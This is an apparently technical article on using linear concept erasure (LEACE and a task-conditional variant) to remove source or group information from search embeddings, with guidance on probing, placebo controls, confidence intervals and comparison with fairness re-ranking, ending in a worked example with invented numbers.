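The shift between outlets can also put irrelevant documents above relevant ones. He et al. give a formula for the loss when the scores are normally distributed and equally spread in each group. Suppose tax stories score two standard deviations above off-topic stories on average, and the outlets have the 80% and 20% shares from the example. Without the shift, a random tax story outranks a random off-topic story 92% of the time, whichever outlets they come from.

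With the shift, a tax story from A outranks an off-topic story from B only 71% of the time. The figure rises to 99% for a tax story from B and an off-topic story from A. But most tax stories come from A and most off-topic stories from B, so the first combination makes up 64% of all pairs and the second only 4%. Overall, the tax story ranks first 79% of the time instead of 92%.

He and colleagues found that this formula's predictions tracked the measured losses for 85 pairs of attributes in face photos, using four image models. They also studied a collection of chest X-rays in which 88% of the images with a chest tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. After LEACE had erased the chest tube information, probes could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A probe without access to the diagnosis did worse than a guess based on the diagnosis alone,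 which on its own would suggest that the erasure had succeeded. These experiments used classifiers on images, and no one has yet measured the same loss in a search index.

### Erasing the attribute within each topic

Real embeddings have no single number that marks the outlet, so a team can't just delete one, but it can compare outlets within the same topic. In the 80/20 example, the average difference between A's and B's tax stories is (0, 1), which is the marker alone. The overall difference, (0.6, 1), also includes the difference in topics.

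He and colleagues turn this idea into an eraser called Task-Conditional LEACE. It uses the same formula as LEACE but removes the differences between groups within each class of a chosen task, such as topic. With two topics and two outlets, it removes at most two dimensions. Fitting the eraser requires both task and group labels, but applying it does not. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that a linear diagnosis classifier had lost under LEACE, while the chest tube remained about as hard to detect among patients with the same diagnosis.

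Search would be harder because it covers thousands of topics. Each additional topic can add a dimension to remove, and a topic with only a handful of stories from each outlet gives a poor estimate of the difference between outlets. Broad topic labels are a reasonable compromise, but outlets can still specialize in different subjects within a broad topic such as politics, and the eraser would remove those differences as if they were outlet information.

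The same comparison within topics shows whether a probe has found more than a topic difference. For two topics and two outlets, the best AUC that the topic alone can give is

0.5 + (difference between the outlets' topic shares) / 2

In the example, this is 0.5 + 0.6/2 = 0.8. A probe that scores 0.88 on the erased embeddings must be using something other than the topic. A score below 0.8 doesn't show whether the probe is using the topic alone, as the X-ray example illustrates. The team should also train and test the probe on stories about one topic at a time. In the example, a linear probe on the tax stories alone would separate the outlets perfectly after LEACE, but would do no better than chance if the team had deleted only the marker.

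### Should an eraser remove proxies?

The case for removing a proxy is strongest when it matters only as a sign of group membership. If a search engine ignores race but ranks posts in African-American English lower, few people would accept the defence that dialect isn't race. Past discrimination can also shape a proxy that looks like merit, such as an unbroken career or a degree from an expensive university. And if a team shares its embeddings and wants to stop others from inferring a person's gender, it doesn't matter to that person whether others could infer it from a pronoun or from their profession.

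But proxies often contain what the searcher is looking for. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* gives the example of CV screening, where erasing gender may make the system worse at recognising a candidate's profession because some professions are strongly associated with gender. He et al. add that if a system has a legitimate reason to use a diagnosis, whatever the diagnosis reveals about other attributes is already permitted, and only additional information counts as a leak. By this argument, the results shown to a reader interested in tax may reveal that source A publishes more on tax than source B, but A's tax stories shouldn't rank below equally good ones from B.

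Part of the dispute comes from treating removal as a single option, when a team can in fact keep a proxy, delete it or compensate for it. LEACE compensates. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women apply for a job, and the score gives one point for a career without a break. If 90% of the men and 60% of the women get the point, LEACE would add 0.15 to each woman's score and subtract 0.15 from each man's:

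| Candidate | Keep the proxy | Compensate with LEACE | Delete the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, no break | 1 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Woman, no break | 1 | 1.15 | 0 |
| Man, break | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Woman, break | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

People who think career breaks reflect an unequal share of child care may favour compensation, while those who think identical records deserve identical scores will reject it. If career breaks don't predict how well people do the job, deleting the proxy satisfies both groups, because all four candidates then score the same. The two views conflict only when the proxy is relevant to the job. A team faces the same conflict between equal exposure and equal treatment when it chooses what to measure.

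A team can sort proxies by asking whether a well-informed searcher would want each one to affect the order of results, the same question it used to choose its measure. If the searcher would not, as with house style, the team can label the proxy and erase it along with the outlet. If the searcher would, as with jurisdiction, the team needs to compare outlets within each jurisdiction. Polished writing can belong to either group.

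This approach works only for proxies that someone has recorded. Fan and colleagues point out that unrecorded attributes stay in the embeddings, and that it is unclear whether erasing a recorded attribute increases or reduces the bias the unrecorded ones cause. Suppose outlet A's articles are longer on average than outlet B's, and the retriever favours long articles. Erasing the outlet from the embeddings removes this average difference, but the retriever will still favour the longer articles within each outlet.

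## Testing the claim that erasure made a ranking fairer

A team that wants to claim erasure made a ranking fairer has to test that directly, because lower leakage and higher recall don't establish it. The table lists the steps in order, with the result at each step that should make the team doubt or drop the claim.

| Step | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the unwanted effect, the improvement required and the acceptable loss of accuracy | The main measure changes once the results are in |
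| 2. Fit the eraser on separate data, keeping linked documents together | The gain disappears on new documents |
| 3. Probe the erased embeddings with linear and nonlinear classifiers | A new linear probe still does well |
| 4. Measure rankings on held-out queries, with a placebo for comparison | The placebo does as well as the eraser |
| 5. Compare documents of equal relevance and topic from different groups | One group still ranks higher |
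| 6. Report each query type and subgroup | The average improves while one group loses |
| 7. Repeat with other random seeds and retrievers | The effect changes direction |
| 8. Calculate intervals over queries | The whole interval is below the required improvement |
| 9. Test accuracy on unrelated collections | The loss exceeds the limit |
| 10. Repeat after the index changes | The original gap returns |

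### Setting the terms in advance

A search team can choose from several fairness measures and split each by group, query type and rank cut-off, so some results will improve by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real change, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. The team should therefore choose one main measure before it sees any results.

In their study of face photos, He and colleagues explored their ideas on the photos of 20% of the people and did not look at the rest until they had fixed their hypotheses and margins. A search team can divide its queries in the same way.

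Singh and Prasad (2026), in *When Is a Cheap Fairness Edit Safe?*, turn such margins into a formal rule for systems that match applicants with places, as in university admissions. Their eraser resembles LEACE but has adjustable strength. The rule tries several strengths and returns "Pass" if one closes enough of the gap between groups while keeping enough of the match quality, and "Kill" if none does. It returns "Out-of-Scope" for markets where the institutions disagree too much about how to rank applicants. The thresholds come from separate calibration data.

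On 30 synthetic markets, the rule always produced the result that Singh and Prasad had specified beforehand. Markets passed when the attribute biased the scores but was almost unrelated to merit, and failed when the attribute was closely tied to merit and caused little bias. This is a favourable test, because the amount of bias in real markets is unknown. The form of the rule still suits search, where a team could require erasure to close at least half of the gap and lower nDCG@10 by no more than 0.01.

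### Splitting the documents and probing them

He and colleagues fit the eraser on one part of the data, train the probes on another and test them on a third. The probes therefore don't use the fitting sample, where a linear probe performs at chance by construction.

Documents that describe the same thing, such as translations of a ruling, belong in the same part of the data split. Kiepura and colleagues kept all such groups together, and for Swiss federal laws they also kept all articles of a law together when fitting the eraser. Splitting linked documents can make leakage look too low. Once an eraser has removed most of the language signal, the closest training document to a German ruling may be its French translation. A nonlinear probe that has memorised the French text will then label the German one as French.

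To keep the topic from inflating or hiding the leakage, He and colleagues use a conditional AUC, which compares only documents on the same topic:

conditional AUC = Σ (share of pairs in topic w) × (AUC within topic w)

Each pair consists of one document from each source. If outlet A has 80 tax stories and 20 others, and outlet B has 20 tax stories and 80 others, each topic contributes 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs, so the two topics count equally. An AUC of 0.9 for tax stories and 0.5 for the others averages to 0.7. The team should also look at each topic's AUC, because 0.9 and 0.1 would average to 0.5. In chest X-ray tests, He and colleagues calculated the measure only when each diagnosis group had at least 20 test images with a chest tube and 20 without.

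If a linear probe can still predict the attribute on new documents, the team should refit the eraser on a larger or more representative sample before going on. If only a nonlinear probe can, the team can't claim that the attribute is gone, but the ranking may still have improved.

### Comparing equally relevant documents

The test queries should not be used to choose the eraser or its settings, but the candidates should include the whole index. Kiepura and colleagues searched for held-out documents among all the transformed documents, including those used for fitting and those without a counterpart. Searching only the held-out half would have given a higher recall because there would have been fewer wrong answers among the candidates.

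The most direct test of equal treatment compares documents that assessors judged equally relevant to the same query. Suppose two such stories from outlet A are at ranks 1 and 4, and two from outlet B are at ranks 2 and 6. A's story ranks higher in three of the four pairs that match a story from A with one from B, or 75%, where 50% would mean no advantage. The team can also score the same list by exposure, using the weights from nDCG. A's stories receive 1.43 points and B's 0.99, so B has 41% of the exposure. If the outlets have different numbers of relevant stories, the team should first divide each outlet's points by its number of relevant stories.

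This comparison is only as reliable as the relevance judgments. If assessors have judged only the documents the old system returned, many relevant documents from the disadvantaged source will have no label. Assessors should judge the top results from both before and after erasure, ideally with the source hidden. Matching the documents on topic also helps, because the documents relevant to a broad query can span several subjects, which the outlets may cover unevenly.

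A combined score doesn't show how well a ranking does on each attribute. When Samuel and colleagues gave a re-ranking model called Rank1 a list with nearly all the relevant documents at the top, the resulting ranking's official TREC score (relevance times exposure fairness) was 0.35 for all attributes combined. For single attributes, it was 0.95 for the languages in which an article exists, 0.94 for gender and 0.83 for the region the article is about. Region had the lowest single-attribute score with every model. Samuel and colleagues suggest that this is because the text often doesn't mention the region.

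The team should also report results separately for each query type, because erasing the publisher may help when the queries are whole articles but have no effect when they are typed questions. Queries that depend on the erased attribute, such as a search for a female prime minister, should have their own group, and the team should expect accuracy to fall on them.

### Repeats and intervals

A different random split of the documents produces a different eraser. Kiepura and colleagues repeated their main tests with five seeds. On the Supreme Court summaries, the standard deviation of Recall@10 across seeds was 0.008 with true publisher labels but 0.034 with k-means labels, so a single run with k-means labels could have been misleading. Retrievers also vary with their seeds, and one of the 25 versions of Contriever failed.

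Variation between queries is a separate source of uncertainty, commonly measured with the bootstrap. From 500 test queries, a program draws 500 at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the average change due to erasure. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Kiepura and colleagues used 10,000 draws when they tested their erasers on unrelated collections. Each draw must use the same queries for the original and erased embeddings, or differences in query difficulty will widen the interval.

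An interval that includes zero doesn't show that erasure had no effect, since a small test could miss even a large one. To show that two systems were about equally fair, Samuel and colleagues used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin in either direction. They chose a margin of 0.05 and corrected for the number of tests, and every re-ranking model passed. That margin is generous, because the fairness measure stayed between 0.33 and 0.35 throughout the experiment, and some models might have failed with a stricter one.

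A team can use the required improvement as the margin for a fairness claim. If a gap has to shrink by at least 4 points, an interval of 5 to 9 points for the reduction supports the claim, and an interval of −1 to 2 refutes it. An interval of 1 to 8 is inconclusive, and the team needs more queries.

The team should report the same intervals for the accuracy tests on unrelated collections. These tests matter most if other applications use the same index. The team should apply the eraser to these collections without refitting it, as it would in practice. Kiepura and colleagues also checked that none of the test texts had appeared in the fitting data.

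The test result applies only to the retriever and documents used in the test. Replacing the retriever makes the eraser useless, because the new embeddings have a different coordinate system. Adding documents makes the eraser outdated more gradually. Suppose outlet A has 1,000 stories and adds 1,000 about an election, and for some query the new stories score 0.2 higher on average than the old ones. A's average score rises by 0.1, and an eraser refitted then will treat part of the election coverage as a mark of the outlet. Keeping the old eraser and refitting it can both change what ranks first, so either choice calls for a new measurement.

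### Why a placebo is needed

Any edit to the embeddings can change retrieval, even one unrelated to the attribute. A placebo eraser controls for this by making a comparable edit without using the attribute's labels. Kiepura and colleagues included one in their tests. The table gives their Recall@10 and the AUC of a linear probe for the publisher or language, all with multilingual-E5-small.

| Treatment | Supreme Court, Recall@10 | Supreme Court, AUC | Swiss summaries, Recall@10 | Swiss summaries, AUC |
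|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.626 | 0.999 | 0.492 | 0.999 |
| LEACE with random directions | 0.767 | 0.861 | 0.911 | 0.781 |
| LEACE with autoencoder directions | 0.774 | 0.727 | 0.914 | 0.616 |
| LEACE with true labels | 0.800 | 0.615 | 0.969 | 0.577 |

Erasing random directions produced 81% of the labelled eraser's gain on the Supreme Court summaries and 88% on the Swiss ones. Using the true labels added only 0.033 and 0.058, respectively. These differences are several times the variation between seeds, so the labels probably helped, but by much less than appears from comparing the labelled eraser with the unaltered embeddings.

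Kiepura and colleagues matched the size of the placebo's edit to that of the autoencoder method, which changes the embeddings by 30% of their total variance on the Supreme Court summaries and 36% on the Swiss ones. The placebo had to remove 40 to 43 random directions to match this, whereas LEACE with three true sources removes two dimensions. The placebo is therefore a fair test of the autoencoder method, and the two had almost the same recall. The comparison doesn't show what a random edit the size of LEACE's would have achieved.

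The random directions were also not a neutral treatment. The placebo measures each embedding along some random directions and then asks LEACE to remove everything correlated with those measurements. For a single direction r, this gives

x′ = x − Σr × (r·(x − μ)) / (r·Σr)

where Σ is the covariance matrix and μ the mean. The edit runs along Σr and not along r itself. Multiplying by Σ turns the edit towards the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and in these collections those directions largely reflect the source.

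For example, each embedding might consist of a content value, 1 or −1, and a source marker, 3 or −3, with the two uncorrelated. The covariance matrix Σ then has 1 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose a query document is at (1, 3), a match from the other source is at (1, −3), and a mismatch from the same source is at (−1, 3). If r is (1, 1), Σr is (1, 9), which points almost entirely along the marker axis.

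| Document | Unaltered | Dot product with query | After LEACE with r | Dot product with query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (1, 3) | | (0.6, −0.6) | |
| Match, other source | (1, −3) | −8 | (1.2, −1.2) | 1.44 |
| Mismatch, same source | (−1, 3) | 8 | (−1.2, 1.2) | −1.44 |

The right document now ranks first, even though the eraser never received a source label. Deleting the component along (1, 1) would have left the wrong document ahead, with scores of 4 and −4.

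The placebo result therefore means that higher recall alone can't show that an eraser worked because it targeted the source. But the placebo also removed much of the source signal, as the fall in AUC confirms, so its success doesn't show that the source was harmless. Another of Kiepura and colleagues' controls doesn't rule out the source explanation either. When they deleted the autoencoder's directions without using LEACE, the probe's AUC stayed at 0.995 or above, yet Recall@10 rose to 0.746 on the Supreme Court summaries and 0.894 on the Swiss ones. The deletion probably shrank the source signal until it hardly affected a dot product, though a probe could still detect it.

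### Choosing a placebo

Another option is to shuffle the labels among the documents and fit the same kind of eraser to the shuffled labels. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used this control when erasing a measure of spatial extent from a model's internal values. A probe for redshift, a different property, explained 91.8% of the variance before erasure, 86.5% after erasure with the real labels and 90.8% after erasure with shuffled ones. Most of the loss was therefore specific to erasing spatial extent.

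Running LEACE with shuffled labels removes the same number of dimensions as the real erasure, but it doesn't match the size of the edit. In a large sample, shuffling makes LEACE delete random directions from the whitened embeddings. With three classes and 384 dimensions, these hold about 2/384, or 0.5%, of the total variance on average, while a real source direction can account for 20%. A team should therefore run two placebos: shuffled labels, which leave the source information nearly intact, and random directions matched to the size of the real edit. LangSAE Editing included a similar reconstruction-only test, which ran the autoencoder with no units switched off.

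Targeted erasure had a clearly larger effect than a random edit in two studies, though neither ranked documents. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) reports that targeted erasure reduced the gap between groups in how often classifiers recognised their members correctly, while deleting random directions barely changed it. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), erasing negation from the eleventh layer of BERT reduced the distances between sentence pairs by 9.9%, compared with 0.1% for a random edit of equal size.

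A team can also test the claim by restoring the erased information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) pairs a random-projection control with a test of whether a model recovers when it receives the true labels of the erased property. In two of its three cases, random projections did more damage than INLP, so the damage from INLP was weak evidence about the property itself. In a search index, a team can run a similar recovery test by adding each source's original mean difference back to the erased embeddings. If the ranking gap returns, the difference in means was at least part of the cause.

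### Erasure compared with re-ranking

Re-ranking changes the order of the results without changing the embeddings. The same test should include it, because it may reach the team's goal more directly.

hyperFA\*IR, a method by Cartier van Dissel and colleagues, first checks whether a list could plausibly have come from a random draw. Suppose 30 of 100 candidates belong to a protected group. A random top ten would include none of them 2.3% of the time, and one or none 13.6% of the time. In a single test at the 10% level, a top ten with no protected candidates therefore fails, but a top ten with one passes, even though a proportional share would be three. The full method can test the top one, top two and so on, using a stricter threshold for each test to keep the overall error rate at 10%.

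If a list fails, the algorithm moves protected candidates up just far enough to pass. It keeps the order within each group and chooses the highest-scoring list that meets the constraint. The guarantee covers the number of protected candidates at each cut-off, relative to the group's share of all candidates. It doesn't account for relevance, so a source with 30% of the candidates but 5% of the relevant ones would still count as under-represented.

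*Towards FairRAG* (Tikoo, 2026) tested re-ranking for a chatbot that answers from retrieved Wikipedia biographies. The collection had equal numbers of women and men, but standard retrieval gave women only 12.5% of the exposure in the first five results. One re-ranker tracked exposure as it filled the list and adjusted each group's chance of selection, while another aimed only for a balanced count of women and men.

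| Ranking | Women's share of exposure | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.5% | 86.5% |
| Random order weighted by relevance | 9.4% | 77.9% |
| Balanced count | 29.2% | 87.5% |
| Tracked exposure | 52.3% | 61.0% |

Utility here is the share of people in the chatbot's answer who were correctly cited from the retrieved articles, so it measures relevance only indirectly. Each method had 80 trials with one small language model, and the size of the loss may differ in other systems. Still, the study shows that a team should expect to lose some utility when it forces exposure towards a target. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies the target at a later stage, the chatbot's answer, by choosing documents to balance their relevance against the bias they cause there.

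| | LEACE | hyperFA\*IR | Tracked exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it secures | Equal average scores over the fitting data | No implausibly low count at the tested cut-offs | Exposure close to a chosen target, on average |
| Group labels at query time | None | One for each candidate | One for each candidate |
| Main cost | Loss of content correlated with the attribute | Some higher-scoring documents move down | Possibly a large loss of relevance |

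Erasure needs group labels only for the sample used to fit it, which is an advantage when labels are missing or unlawful to use, as they may be for gender or ethnicity. To compare the methods, a team can adjust the re-ranker until it gives the same exposure as erasure, then check which list has the higher nDCG.

### A worked verdict

The numbers in this example are invented. A news archive holds stories from outlets A and B. Readers can type a query or click on "related stories", which uses the whole story they are reading as the query. B complains that its stories rank below equally relevant ones from A when readers type a query. B's share of the exposure, adjusted for the number of relevant stories from each outlet, is 42%. Before fitting an eraser, the team decides that this share must rise by at least 4 percentage points and that nDCG@10 on other collections may fall by at most 0.01.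 The placebo uses random directions and changes the embeddings by the same amount as the labelled eraser.

| Measure | Unaltered | Placebo | LEACE | Change with LEACE (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, AUC | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.58 | −0.41 (−0.43 to −0.39) |
| Neural probe, AUC | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.87 | −0.12 (−0.14 to −0.10) |
| Related stories from the other outlet, Recall@10 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.63 | +0.11 (0.07 to 0.15) |
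| B's exposure at equal relevance, typed queries | 42.0% | 42.1% | 42.4% | +0.4 points (−0.8 to 1.6) |
| Other collections, nDCG@10 | 0.481 | 0.480 | 0.479 | −0.002 (−0.006 to 0.002) |

After erasure, the outlet is much harder to detect, although a neural probe still finds it. The "related stories" feature has improved, but the placebo accounts for a little under half of the gain. The loss on other collections is within the limit even at the bottom of its interval. The claim of a fairer ranking fails, however, because the top of the interval for the change in B's exposure is only 1.6 points. The test was therefore large enough to rule out the 4-point improvement the team required.

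The result is mixed because the two types of query differ. A whole story used as a query carries its outlet's style, which raised the ranking of other stories from that outlet until LEACE removed the signal. Typed queries carry almost no house style, so B's disadvantage there must have another cause. Suppose the team reads some of the stories and finds that A's name their subject in the first sentence, while B's open with an anecdote. The embeddings of A's stories then lie further along the direction for their subject. Over hundreds of subjects, these shifts point in different directions and largely cancel, so the outlets' average embeddings barely differ and LEACE has little to remove.

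The team can keep the eraser for related stories and report the gain in recall. For typed queries, it should tell B that the gap remains, then test a re-ranker or try embedding a summary of each story instead of its opening.
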